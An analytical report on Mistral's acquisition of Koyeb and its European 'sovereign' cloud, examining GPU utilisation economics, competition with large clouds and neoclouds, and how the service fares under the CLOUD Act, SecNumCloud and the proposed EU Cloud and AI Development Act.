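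Mistral can also adapt its model servers and cloud software to each other. For example, it can prepare its own model servers for snapshots, which is harder with containers that customers upload.

Owning the software also means that Mistral doesn't have to find a new system if a partner turns to other markets, as Fluidstack did.

None of these advantages automatically reaches the customer. According to the trade article, model developers move into infrastructure "to lock in enterprise customers and capture higher margins". Mistral could keep all the savings. If the heating firm bought its model, GPU and hosting from Mistral, it would have one bill and one company to call, but leaving would take more work. Open weights limit this problem because the firm could run the same model elsewhere.

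A company can also get the technical benefits without owning the machines. Varughese writes of "owning or tightly integrating" infrastructure, and a model developer can integrate closely with a cloud provider it rents from if both have a reason to cooperate.

The harder objection is that Mistral lacks the scale of the largest clouds. Amazon, Google and Microsoft spread the cost of their software over far more machines and buy chips in far larger quantities. A small provider that saves money by combining two layers can still be more expensive than a large one that buys well. Ram said that Mistral trailed the largest clouds in access to GPUs and in cost efficiency. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research thought Koyeb mattered because Mistral spent so little on infrastructure, and better software would get more inference out of fewer machines. He expected this to help with specialised work for companies,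 but thought it "unlikely at this point" that Mistral could compete with the big clouds in general inference.

Both analysts spoke in February, before the Microsoft agreement and the €3 billion round. Mistral now has more money and customers, but its planned gigawatt of capacity is still small compared with what the American companies are building.

Whether customers pay less is still unknown. A fair test would compare the price of the same open model, running at the same speed, on Mistral's machines and on a competitor's. GLM-5.2 would be a good candidate because other providers can host it too.

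### What fuller use of the GPUs would be worth

Mistral expected Koyeb to help it get more work out of its GPUs. The $830 million loan corresponds to 13,800 GPUs, or about $60,000 each. If, for example, better software raised the share of time they spend on useful work from 50% to 55%, the gain would equal the full-time work of 690 GPUs, worth about $41 million at that price.

Mistral would have to spend more than that to get the same gain by buying hardware, because the new GPUs would also be idle half the time. It would need 1,380 of them, costing $83 million. If its GPUs were already busy 90% of the time, it would need about 770, costing $46 million.

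The $41 million is a one-time saving on equipment. Spread over an assumed five-year life, it comes to about $8 million a year, roughly three times GetLatka's figure for Koyeb's 2025 revenue. On the same basis, a 3.5-point improvement would cover Koyeb's estimated price.

The price per GPU is only a rough estimate, because the loan also pays to start operating the data centre, according to the Dutch news site IO+, and may not cover the project's full cost.

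The calculation leaves out the engineers' salaries and electricity, which GPUs use more of when busy. It also assumes that somebody wants the extra computing. If 690 more GPUs' worth of work sold at Koyeb's B200 price of $5.50 an hour, it would bring in $33 million a year. Where a customer has rented a block of GPUs for several years, Mistral earns the same amount however well the customer uses them.

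Koyeb's methods may also yield less than five points. Training keeps its GPUs occupied around the clock, so stopping idle programs doesn't help. The API already fills many idle periods by sending different customers' questions to the same copy of a model. The methods would probably help most when a company needs its own adapted model but uses it only part of the day.

Suppose each such company has eight GPUs, and sharing them with others halves the number it needs. That frees four GPUs per company, so Mistral would need about 170 such companies to free 690. In September it reported a little over 125 large corporate customers, including those who run its models elsewhere. Koyeb's engineers may find other savings, such as by restoring failed servers faster, but sharing alone would not get Mistral to five points soon.

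### Staying on other companies' clouds

Mistral could have remained a model developer and left the computing infrastructure to other companies. It would have avoided the loans and long leases, and could have put more of its money into research. *Full-Stack Cloud AI vs Independents*, by the research firm Sacra, explains the danger of this approach. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer a choice of models as one feature among many, alongside the customer's data, security settings and applications. A customer can then replace one developer's model with another's quite easily, without leaving the cloud company.

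Sacra presents Anthropic as an example of a company that relies on other companies' clouds. Anthropic sells its models directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. It also rents computing from competitors. *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power* (2026), an AFP report in New Vision, mentions Anthropic's May deal with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and its talks about using Meta's infrastructure. Anthropic's success is good evidence that a model developer doesn't need to own its cloud.

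It is less clear that Mistral could do the same. Customers will look for Anthropic's models on any cloud because those models are among the strongest available. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* ("Has Mistral already lost, or understood where to reposition itself?") places Mistral well behind in the race for the best language models. A developer in that position has more reason to sell something besides its models.

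Cohere, a Canadian developer that also sells mainly to companies, took a third approach. Sacra's *Mistral Pivoting to Sovereign Platform* contrasts Cohere, which builds more software on top of its customers' existing clouds, with Mistral, which used Koyeb to expand into computing infrastructure. Cohere's approach needs much less capital, and it might have suited the many Mistral customers who already run the models on their own systems.

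Mistral has kept part of this option. When it launched Mistral Compute, it promised to keep selling its models through the large clouds, and under the July agreement Microsoft also offers them in Copilot, its AI assistant. FW.MEDIA argued in September that by trying to control more layers, Mistral was expanding its market but also taking on more costs, competitors and dependencies. Microsoft, for example, is now a shareholder in Mistral as well as its distributor, tenant and competitor.

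Mistral told AFP that Microsoft's commitment would help it finance and develop Mistral Compute faster. Mensch said in a report carried by Euronext that the two companies were "closing the gap on the infrastructure side in Europe". Both statements are about capacity, not the kind of software that Koyeb made.

### Competing with specialist clouds

Mistral also competes with companies that concentrate on renting out GPUs, often called neoclouds. Olivier Sichel, the head of Caisse des Dépôts, called Mistral Compute a neocloud in August and said it was "capable of competing on a global scale". His institution had just committed to buying capacity there, which gave him a reason to sound confident.

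Nebius, a Dutch specialist, is building a site in a former Bridgestone tyre factory at Béthune in northern France. Mestayer (2026), in *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d’euros pour son data center*, reported in October that the first 60 megawatts were due to open in December and that the total investment would reach €8 billion. That first phase is larger than Mistral's whole site at Bruyères-le-Châtel.

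A customer who only wants GPUs has little reason to prefer Mistral, unless it is cheaper or has machines available sooner. A company that develops its own models may even have a reason to avoid Mistral, a competitor that could favour its own training when chips are scarce. This concern can't be decisive, since two other AI developers, Black Forest Labs and Kyutai, were among Mistral Compute's launch partners.

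Mistral is in a better position with a manufacturer that wants a model adapted to its own documents, people to help install it and somewhere to run it. Nebius can supply the machines for that project, but Mistral also makes the model and can change it. Koyeb's engineers are most useful for customers like this, who need far fewer GPUs than Microsoft and don't want to manage them.

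## In what sense the resulting cloud is European

Mistral describes its cloud as "sovereign", and some European manufacturers and public bodies may care more about that than about the price. The word has no settled meaning. The EU's Joint Research Centre defines digital sovereignty as the "capacity to exercise strategic independence in the digital domain", according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* gives the narrower aim of keeping the most sensitive data stored in Europe. Mistral also promised "sovereign AI" to Saudi Arabia in its August agreement with HUMAIN, so in its marketing the word means local control for the country that is buying.

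A buyer will learn more by asking where the provider processes data, who owns the provider, which governments can force it to hand over data, who makes its hardware and software, and whether the customer can leave. A service can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (3 June 2026) contains detailed tests for most of them.

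### Where the data goes

Even if the heating firm chooses to have its chatbot's questions handled in Europe, Mistral may transfer some data to subprocessors elsewhere. ServerNews' *Концепция европейского ИИ-суверенитета Mistral AI включает создание 1 ГВт мощностей* (2026) notes that these transfers may matter to public bodies, hospitals and defence companies. A billing company that receives only the firm's usage totals would do no harm, but a support contractor abroad who could read customers' messages might, so a cautious buyer has to check Mistral's list of subprocessors.

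The proposed law is stricter. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would require customer data to stay in the EU even at the lowest of four levels, unless the public buyer explicitly requires otherwise. This includes metadata and telemetry (automatic reports on how a service is running). Mistral's standard terms would probably fail this requirement if its transfers include any such data, though it could offer public customers a version without those transfers.

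Koyeb's platform is less European in this sense, since four of the six core regions it listed in April are in the United States or Asia. Customers can run an application in Frankfurt or Paris, but in the 2021 design that choice did not determine where visitors' requests were decrypted, because a server in Koyeb's worldwide edge network decrypted them before passing them on. If the chatbot ran in Frankfurt, a homeowner in Lyon would normally reach an edge server nearby, though choosing Frankfurt would not guarantee this.

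### Who owns the provider

Mistral is French, and its main shareholder, ASML, is Dutch. Its investors from outside Europe include Nvidia, Microsoft, Samsung, PSG Equity and BlackRock's funds. The investors in the September round together received less than 14.3% of the company, so their new shares alone cannot have given them control.

Under the proposed law, auditors would trace every shareholder up to the ultimate owner and check who can appoint directors or veto strategic decisions, since even a small shareholder can negotiate such rights. They would also look for influence through commercial and financial links. Microsoft's small shareholding may therefore matter less than its computing contract, since Mistral would find it hard to ignore such a large customer.

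The Koyeb purchase changed little here, because Koyeb was already a French company with mainly French backers.

### Which governments can demand the data

European buyers worry most about the American CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to produce data in its possession, custody or control, wherever it stores the data. Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order, which the provider can sometimes contest. Congress passed the Act while the Supreme Court was considering a case in which Microsoft had refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland, arguing that an American warrant did not cover them.

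The Act was still central to the European debate in 2026. ServerNews notes that Microsoft has admitted it could not guarantee sovereignty if American authorities demanded information.

When the heating firm uses Mistral's European service, a French company holds the data, so American investigators would normally have to ask the French authorities for help. French judges can also order Mistral to hand over data, but the heating firm is already subject to French law. The protection against American orders is incomplete because the CLOUD Act applies to providers under American jurisdiction, whatever their nationality. Mistral also sells inference in the United States, and an American court might decide that this business puts the company under its jurisdiction.

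A European location and a European operator are not enough to keep data out of reach of American warrants if the customer's contract is with an American company. This matters here because Microsoft uses Mistral's machines. Suppose Mistral operates two racks of GPUs in France, one serving a French bank directly and the other serving a customer of Microsoft's cloud. An American warrant served on Microsoft could reach its customer's data, because Microsoft controls that data, but it would produce nothing from the bank's rack.

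Koyeb's public platform uses American suppliers. One of the regions on its April 2026 list belongs to Amazon, and the list doesn't show who supplies the servers in the others. Koyeb also reports Cloudflare's faults on its status page, so Cloudflare probably carries some of Koyeb's traffic. The data either company could hand over depends on what it can decrypt.

Koyeb wanted to use different providers in different places partly to "respect sovereignty requirements". That flexibility may be its most useful contribution to Mistral's claim, because Mistral can install Koyeb's software on servers it controls instead of Amazon's.

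### SecNumCloud

France deals with foreign legal demands through SecNumCloud, a qualification that its national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to individual cloud services. Version 3.2 combines technical security rules with legal ones. The provider must have its registered office in the EU, and shareholders based outside the EU may hold no more than 24% each or 39% together. S3NS (2025), a subsidiary of the French defence group Thales, describes the result as "immunity from non-European extraterritorial laws".

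SecNumCloud mainly tests who operates a cloud service and which law applies to it. It does not require European technology, since S3NS qualified in December 2025 with a cloud it offers in partnership with Google.

On 1 September 2026 the French cloud company OVHcloud announced the qualification for its public cloud, and its smaller competitor Numspot did the same for the basic infrastructure it rents out. LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud* (2026) links the announcements to a tightening of French law for companies that handle sensitive state data.

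Mistral Compute does not appear to have the qualification. If Mistral applied, ASML's stake would count as European, while those of Nvidia, Microsoft, Samsung and the American venture funds that backed Mistral's early rounds would count towards the 39% limit. Reports on Mistral's funding do not give the combined size of these non-European stakes.

### Who makes the chips and the software

Mistral is least European in its hardware, because it depends on Nvidia for its GPUs. La Clé Publique says that Mistral can control the data centres, the allocation of computing and the relationship with customers, but that an American company still provides the most critical component.

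Relying on American chips carries a less immediate risk than relying on an American cloud. A cloud company can cut off a customer within the day if its government orders it to. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* cites the abrupt suspension of a leading American AI model, nine days after the Commission presented its proposals, as a recent example of European dependence. If Washington stopped exports of Nvidia chips, the GPUs Mistral already had would keep working, perhaps for years. They would gradually become less secure and less competitive without updates to Nvidia's drivers, the software that operates them.

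Mistral's growth would suffer much sooner. Its 44 megawatts at Bruyères-le-Châtel are less than 5% of the gigawatt of capacity it wants by 2030, so Nvidia has yet to deliver nearly all the chips for that plan.

Koyeb, a French company, wrote the software layer that Mistral acquired, but American companies developed several of the programs underneath it. The scheduler Nomad comes from HashiCorp, now part of IBM, and the networking program Kuma began at the American company Kong. Mistral can maintain its own copy of the open-source components if their developers stop cooperating. However, a supplier can still restrict the use of new versions, as HashiCorp did in 2023 when it changed Nomad's licence to limit competing uses.

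GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Mistral hosts, is less of a problem than its origin suggests. Mistral runs a copy of the weights on its own platform, so the developer, Z.ai, does not need to see customers' questions and cannot withdraw the copy. Z.ai can still stop publishing new versions, and the weights reflect its training choices, including how the model treats subjects that are sensitive in China. Customers can retrain the model, but nobody can find every unwanted behavior by inspecting billions of weights.

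### Whether a customer can leave

Open weights make it easier to leave Mistral. Mistral AI argues that customers can inspect an open model, adapt it and keep what they build with it. If the heating firm runs an open model in an ordinary container on Koyeb, it can move both the model and the container to another host. It would lose Koyeb's method of putting idle applications to sleep and have to redo some settings.

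This argument does not apply to Mistral's closed models. The French state has also been testing those, according to an agreement published by the Ministère de l'Économie (2025). A ministry that builds its software around a closed model can keep its documents and code, but it cannot move the model to another provider without Mistral's permission.

A contract can also bind a customer that could easily move its programs. Amadeus could run its applications elsewhere next year, but it would presumably still have to pay Mistral for the European Compute Units it has committed to buy. The EU's Data Act is meant to make switching between cloud providers easier, but it is unclear how its rules would apply to capacity reserved years in advance. The heating firm, on a monthly Koyeb plan, can leave more easily than Mistral's largest customers.

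### The case for the label and the case against it

Mistral AI bases its claim on the view that companies and countries should control the models they use, choose where those models run and have secure access to computing. Luis Maroto, the chief executive of Amadeus, supports the project for similar reasons, citing "deployment control, and operating continuity". Mistral has a good case by this standard, because a European company operates the service and signs the contracts, the customer can choose European machines, and anyone can keep a copy of the open models if Mistral fails or changes its terms.

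La Clé Publique adds that a sovereign country needs enough capacity and alternatives to be able to choose, but does not have to make every transistor itself. A country that imports chips is in a much better position than one that also rents nearly all its computing from a few foreign companies.

Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, and Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future give less weight to that distinction. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026), they argue that dependence on foreign hardware and on foreign software are closely connected, so an assessment should cover both. They are criticising the proposed law, but their point also applies to Mistral, because Koyeb's software can assign GPUs efficiently but cannot replace the chips or Nvidia's drivers.

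The other objection is scale. The European Commission reports that three non-European companies control more than 70% of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. In August, Stanciuc wrote about Mistral's planned gigawatt of capacity that "almost none of it exists yet". Mistral will also rent part of its capacity to Microsoft, one of the companies it is meant to offer an alternative to.

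The label "European" is fair for how the service is operated and, with some exceptions, for the law that governs it, but it is misleading for the hardware. Mistral AI exaggerated in 2025 when it told customers they could build an AI environment and "own it top to bottom", since they would be renting much of it from Mistral. A provider like this gives real protection to a hospital worried about an American warrant, but much less to a government worried about whether Europe can expand its computing capacity over the next decade.

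### What the proposed EU rules would reward

The Cloud and AI Development Act would make some of these distinctions matter in public contracts. Public buyers would normally have to use services recognised at one of four levels:

| Level | Foreign control of the provider | Staff | Foreign software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed if the provider is established in the EU and the owner's country has no law requiring early reports of security flaws | No general citizenship rule | No special restriction |
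| 2 | Allowed if the foreign owner or government cannot reach customer data or disrupt the service | In the EU; citizenship if the buyer requires it | Allowed with safeguards |
| 3 | Not allowed, unless the Commission makes an exception for the country | EU citizens | Allowed with safeguards |
| 4 | Not allowed | EU citizens | No effective foreign control over its development |

Each member state would identify the public activities that help preserve public order, such as defence and policing, and assign them to levels 2 to 4. Other public bodies would use level 1. Buyers could depart from the rules if no suitable service existed or the cost was disproportionate.

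Much of this market would remain open to American companies. Irion and Warso put about 70% of public-sector activities at level 1, where an American company's European subsidiary can compete. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* puts the most critical tier at roughly 1%. Less than a third of activities would therefore fall under levels 2 and 3. Irion and Warso expect American companies to find ways of reaching level 2.

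The proposal would give a company like Mistral a clear advantage only from level 3 upwards. Level 1 allows foreign control, and an American provider might satisfy the auditors at level 2 if only the customer held the keys to encrypted data. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) claims that no American provider can legally meet the standards because of the CLOUD Act, which is wrong for level 1 and doubtful for level 2.

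Nvidia's chips would not disqualify Mistral, because the European Commission leaves hardware out of the criteria, but the criteria do cover Nvidia's software. At levels 2 and 3, a provider must block remote functions that could disrupt foreign software, have the source code of security-relevant parts audited, and plan for the supplier's failure or for restrictions by its government. Level 4 seems to exclude any service that depends on Nvidia's drivers, since Nvidia controls their development. GLM-5.2 would have a similar problem if auditors treated model weights as software.

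Mistral's landlords could also affect whether its cloud counts as European. Digital Realty is American, and the partners in the Fouju campus include Nvidia and the Emirati firm MGX. From level 3, the ban on foreign control extends to subcontractors that may need access to sensitive information. The ban might not cover a landlord that supplies only space, power and cooling.

Levels 2 to 4 also require a cybersecurity certificate. The EU has not adopted its own certification scheme for cloud services, and national schemes would apply until it does. In France this would presumably mean SecNumCloud, which Mistral Compute seems to lack.

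For innovative cloud and AI services, public buyers would have to give credit for European technology. Mistral's models and Koyeb's software should help a bid, though American chips would not. But the European Commission wants these criteria to be "ancillary and not decisive", so they would rarely change who wins. Member states would also aim to award 25% of their cloud and AI purchases to innovative small and medium-sized companies. Koyeb, with sixteen people, could have qualified before the purchase, but it no longer can because the EU's definition counts a subsidiary together with its parent, and Mistral is too large.

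None of this was law by December 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service still listed the proposal as in progress on 18 November. Most rules would apply only a year after the law enters into force, so not before December 2027. The technology industry association CCIA objects that the proposal discriminates against foreign companies (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). LeMagIT reported in late November that the draft favoured European providers but that the final text might drop this advantage (*CADA Act*, 2026).

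### Numspot and the French public sector

French public buyers already use Mistral's models, often on other companies' clouds. The state's trial, planned to last until June 2026, ran on dedicated SecNumCloud infrastructure from Outscale, owned by the French software company Dassault Systèmes. Deun had announced two Mistral models on Outscale's qualified cloud in *OUTSCALE enriches its offering with Mistral Embed & Mistral Medium*. In November 2025, Outscale added Mistral's assistant for companies and platform for building AI applications, according to Dassault Systèmes' *A New Era of Sovereign AI* (2025).

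The French armed forces signed a framework agreement for Mistral's AI tools in December 2025, according to Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*. The agreement is evidence of demand for Mistral's models, but not for Mistral Compute. The clearest evidence of demand for Mistral Compute is Caisse des Dépôts' commitment to buy Mistral's own capacity.

Caisse des Dépôts also helped found Numspot through its investment arm, Banque des Territoires, alongside Bouygues Telecom, Dassault Systèmes and Docaposte. Numspot and Mistral had already worked together for Caisse des Dépôts, and LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (2026) reports that they were extending the partnership to other public and regulated customers.

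Mistral and Numspot announced the new service on 15 September, two weeks after Numspot's infrastructure won its SecNumCloud qualification (Boero, 2026, *Cocorico, le même jour qu'OVHcloud, Numspot qualifie son cloud IaaS SecNumCloud*). A ministry can use Mistral's models through Numspot without running its own GPUs, and everything stays on Numspot's infrastructure in France. The qualification did not automatically cover the new service, so the partners began a separate process for it (Boero, 2026, *Mistral et Numspot s'allient pour une intelligence artificielle 100 % made in France*). Customers had to request access through Numspot's sales team (Le Monde Informatique, *Mistral AI s'allie à NumSpot pour proposer une IA hébergée en France*).

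Numspot provides the GPUs, assigns work to them, monitors and updates the system, and adds capacity when demand rises. Koyeb's platform does much the same for its own customers. Seven months after announcing the Koyeb purchase, Mistral still relied on its partner Numspot for this work in the market where buyers care most about sovereignty. It had a good reason, since Numspot already had qualified infrastructure. To serve these customers from its own cloud, Mistral would have to get the same qualification for its machines and for whatever it has built from Koyeb's software.
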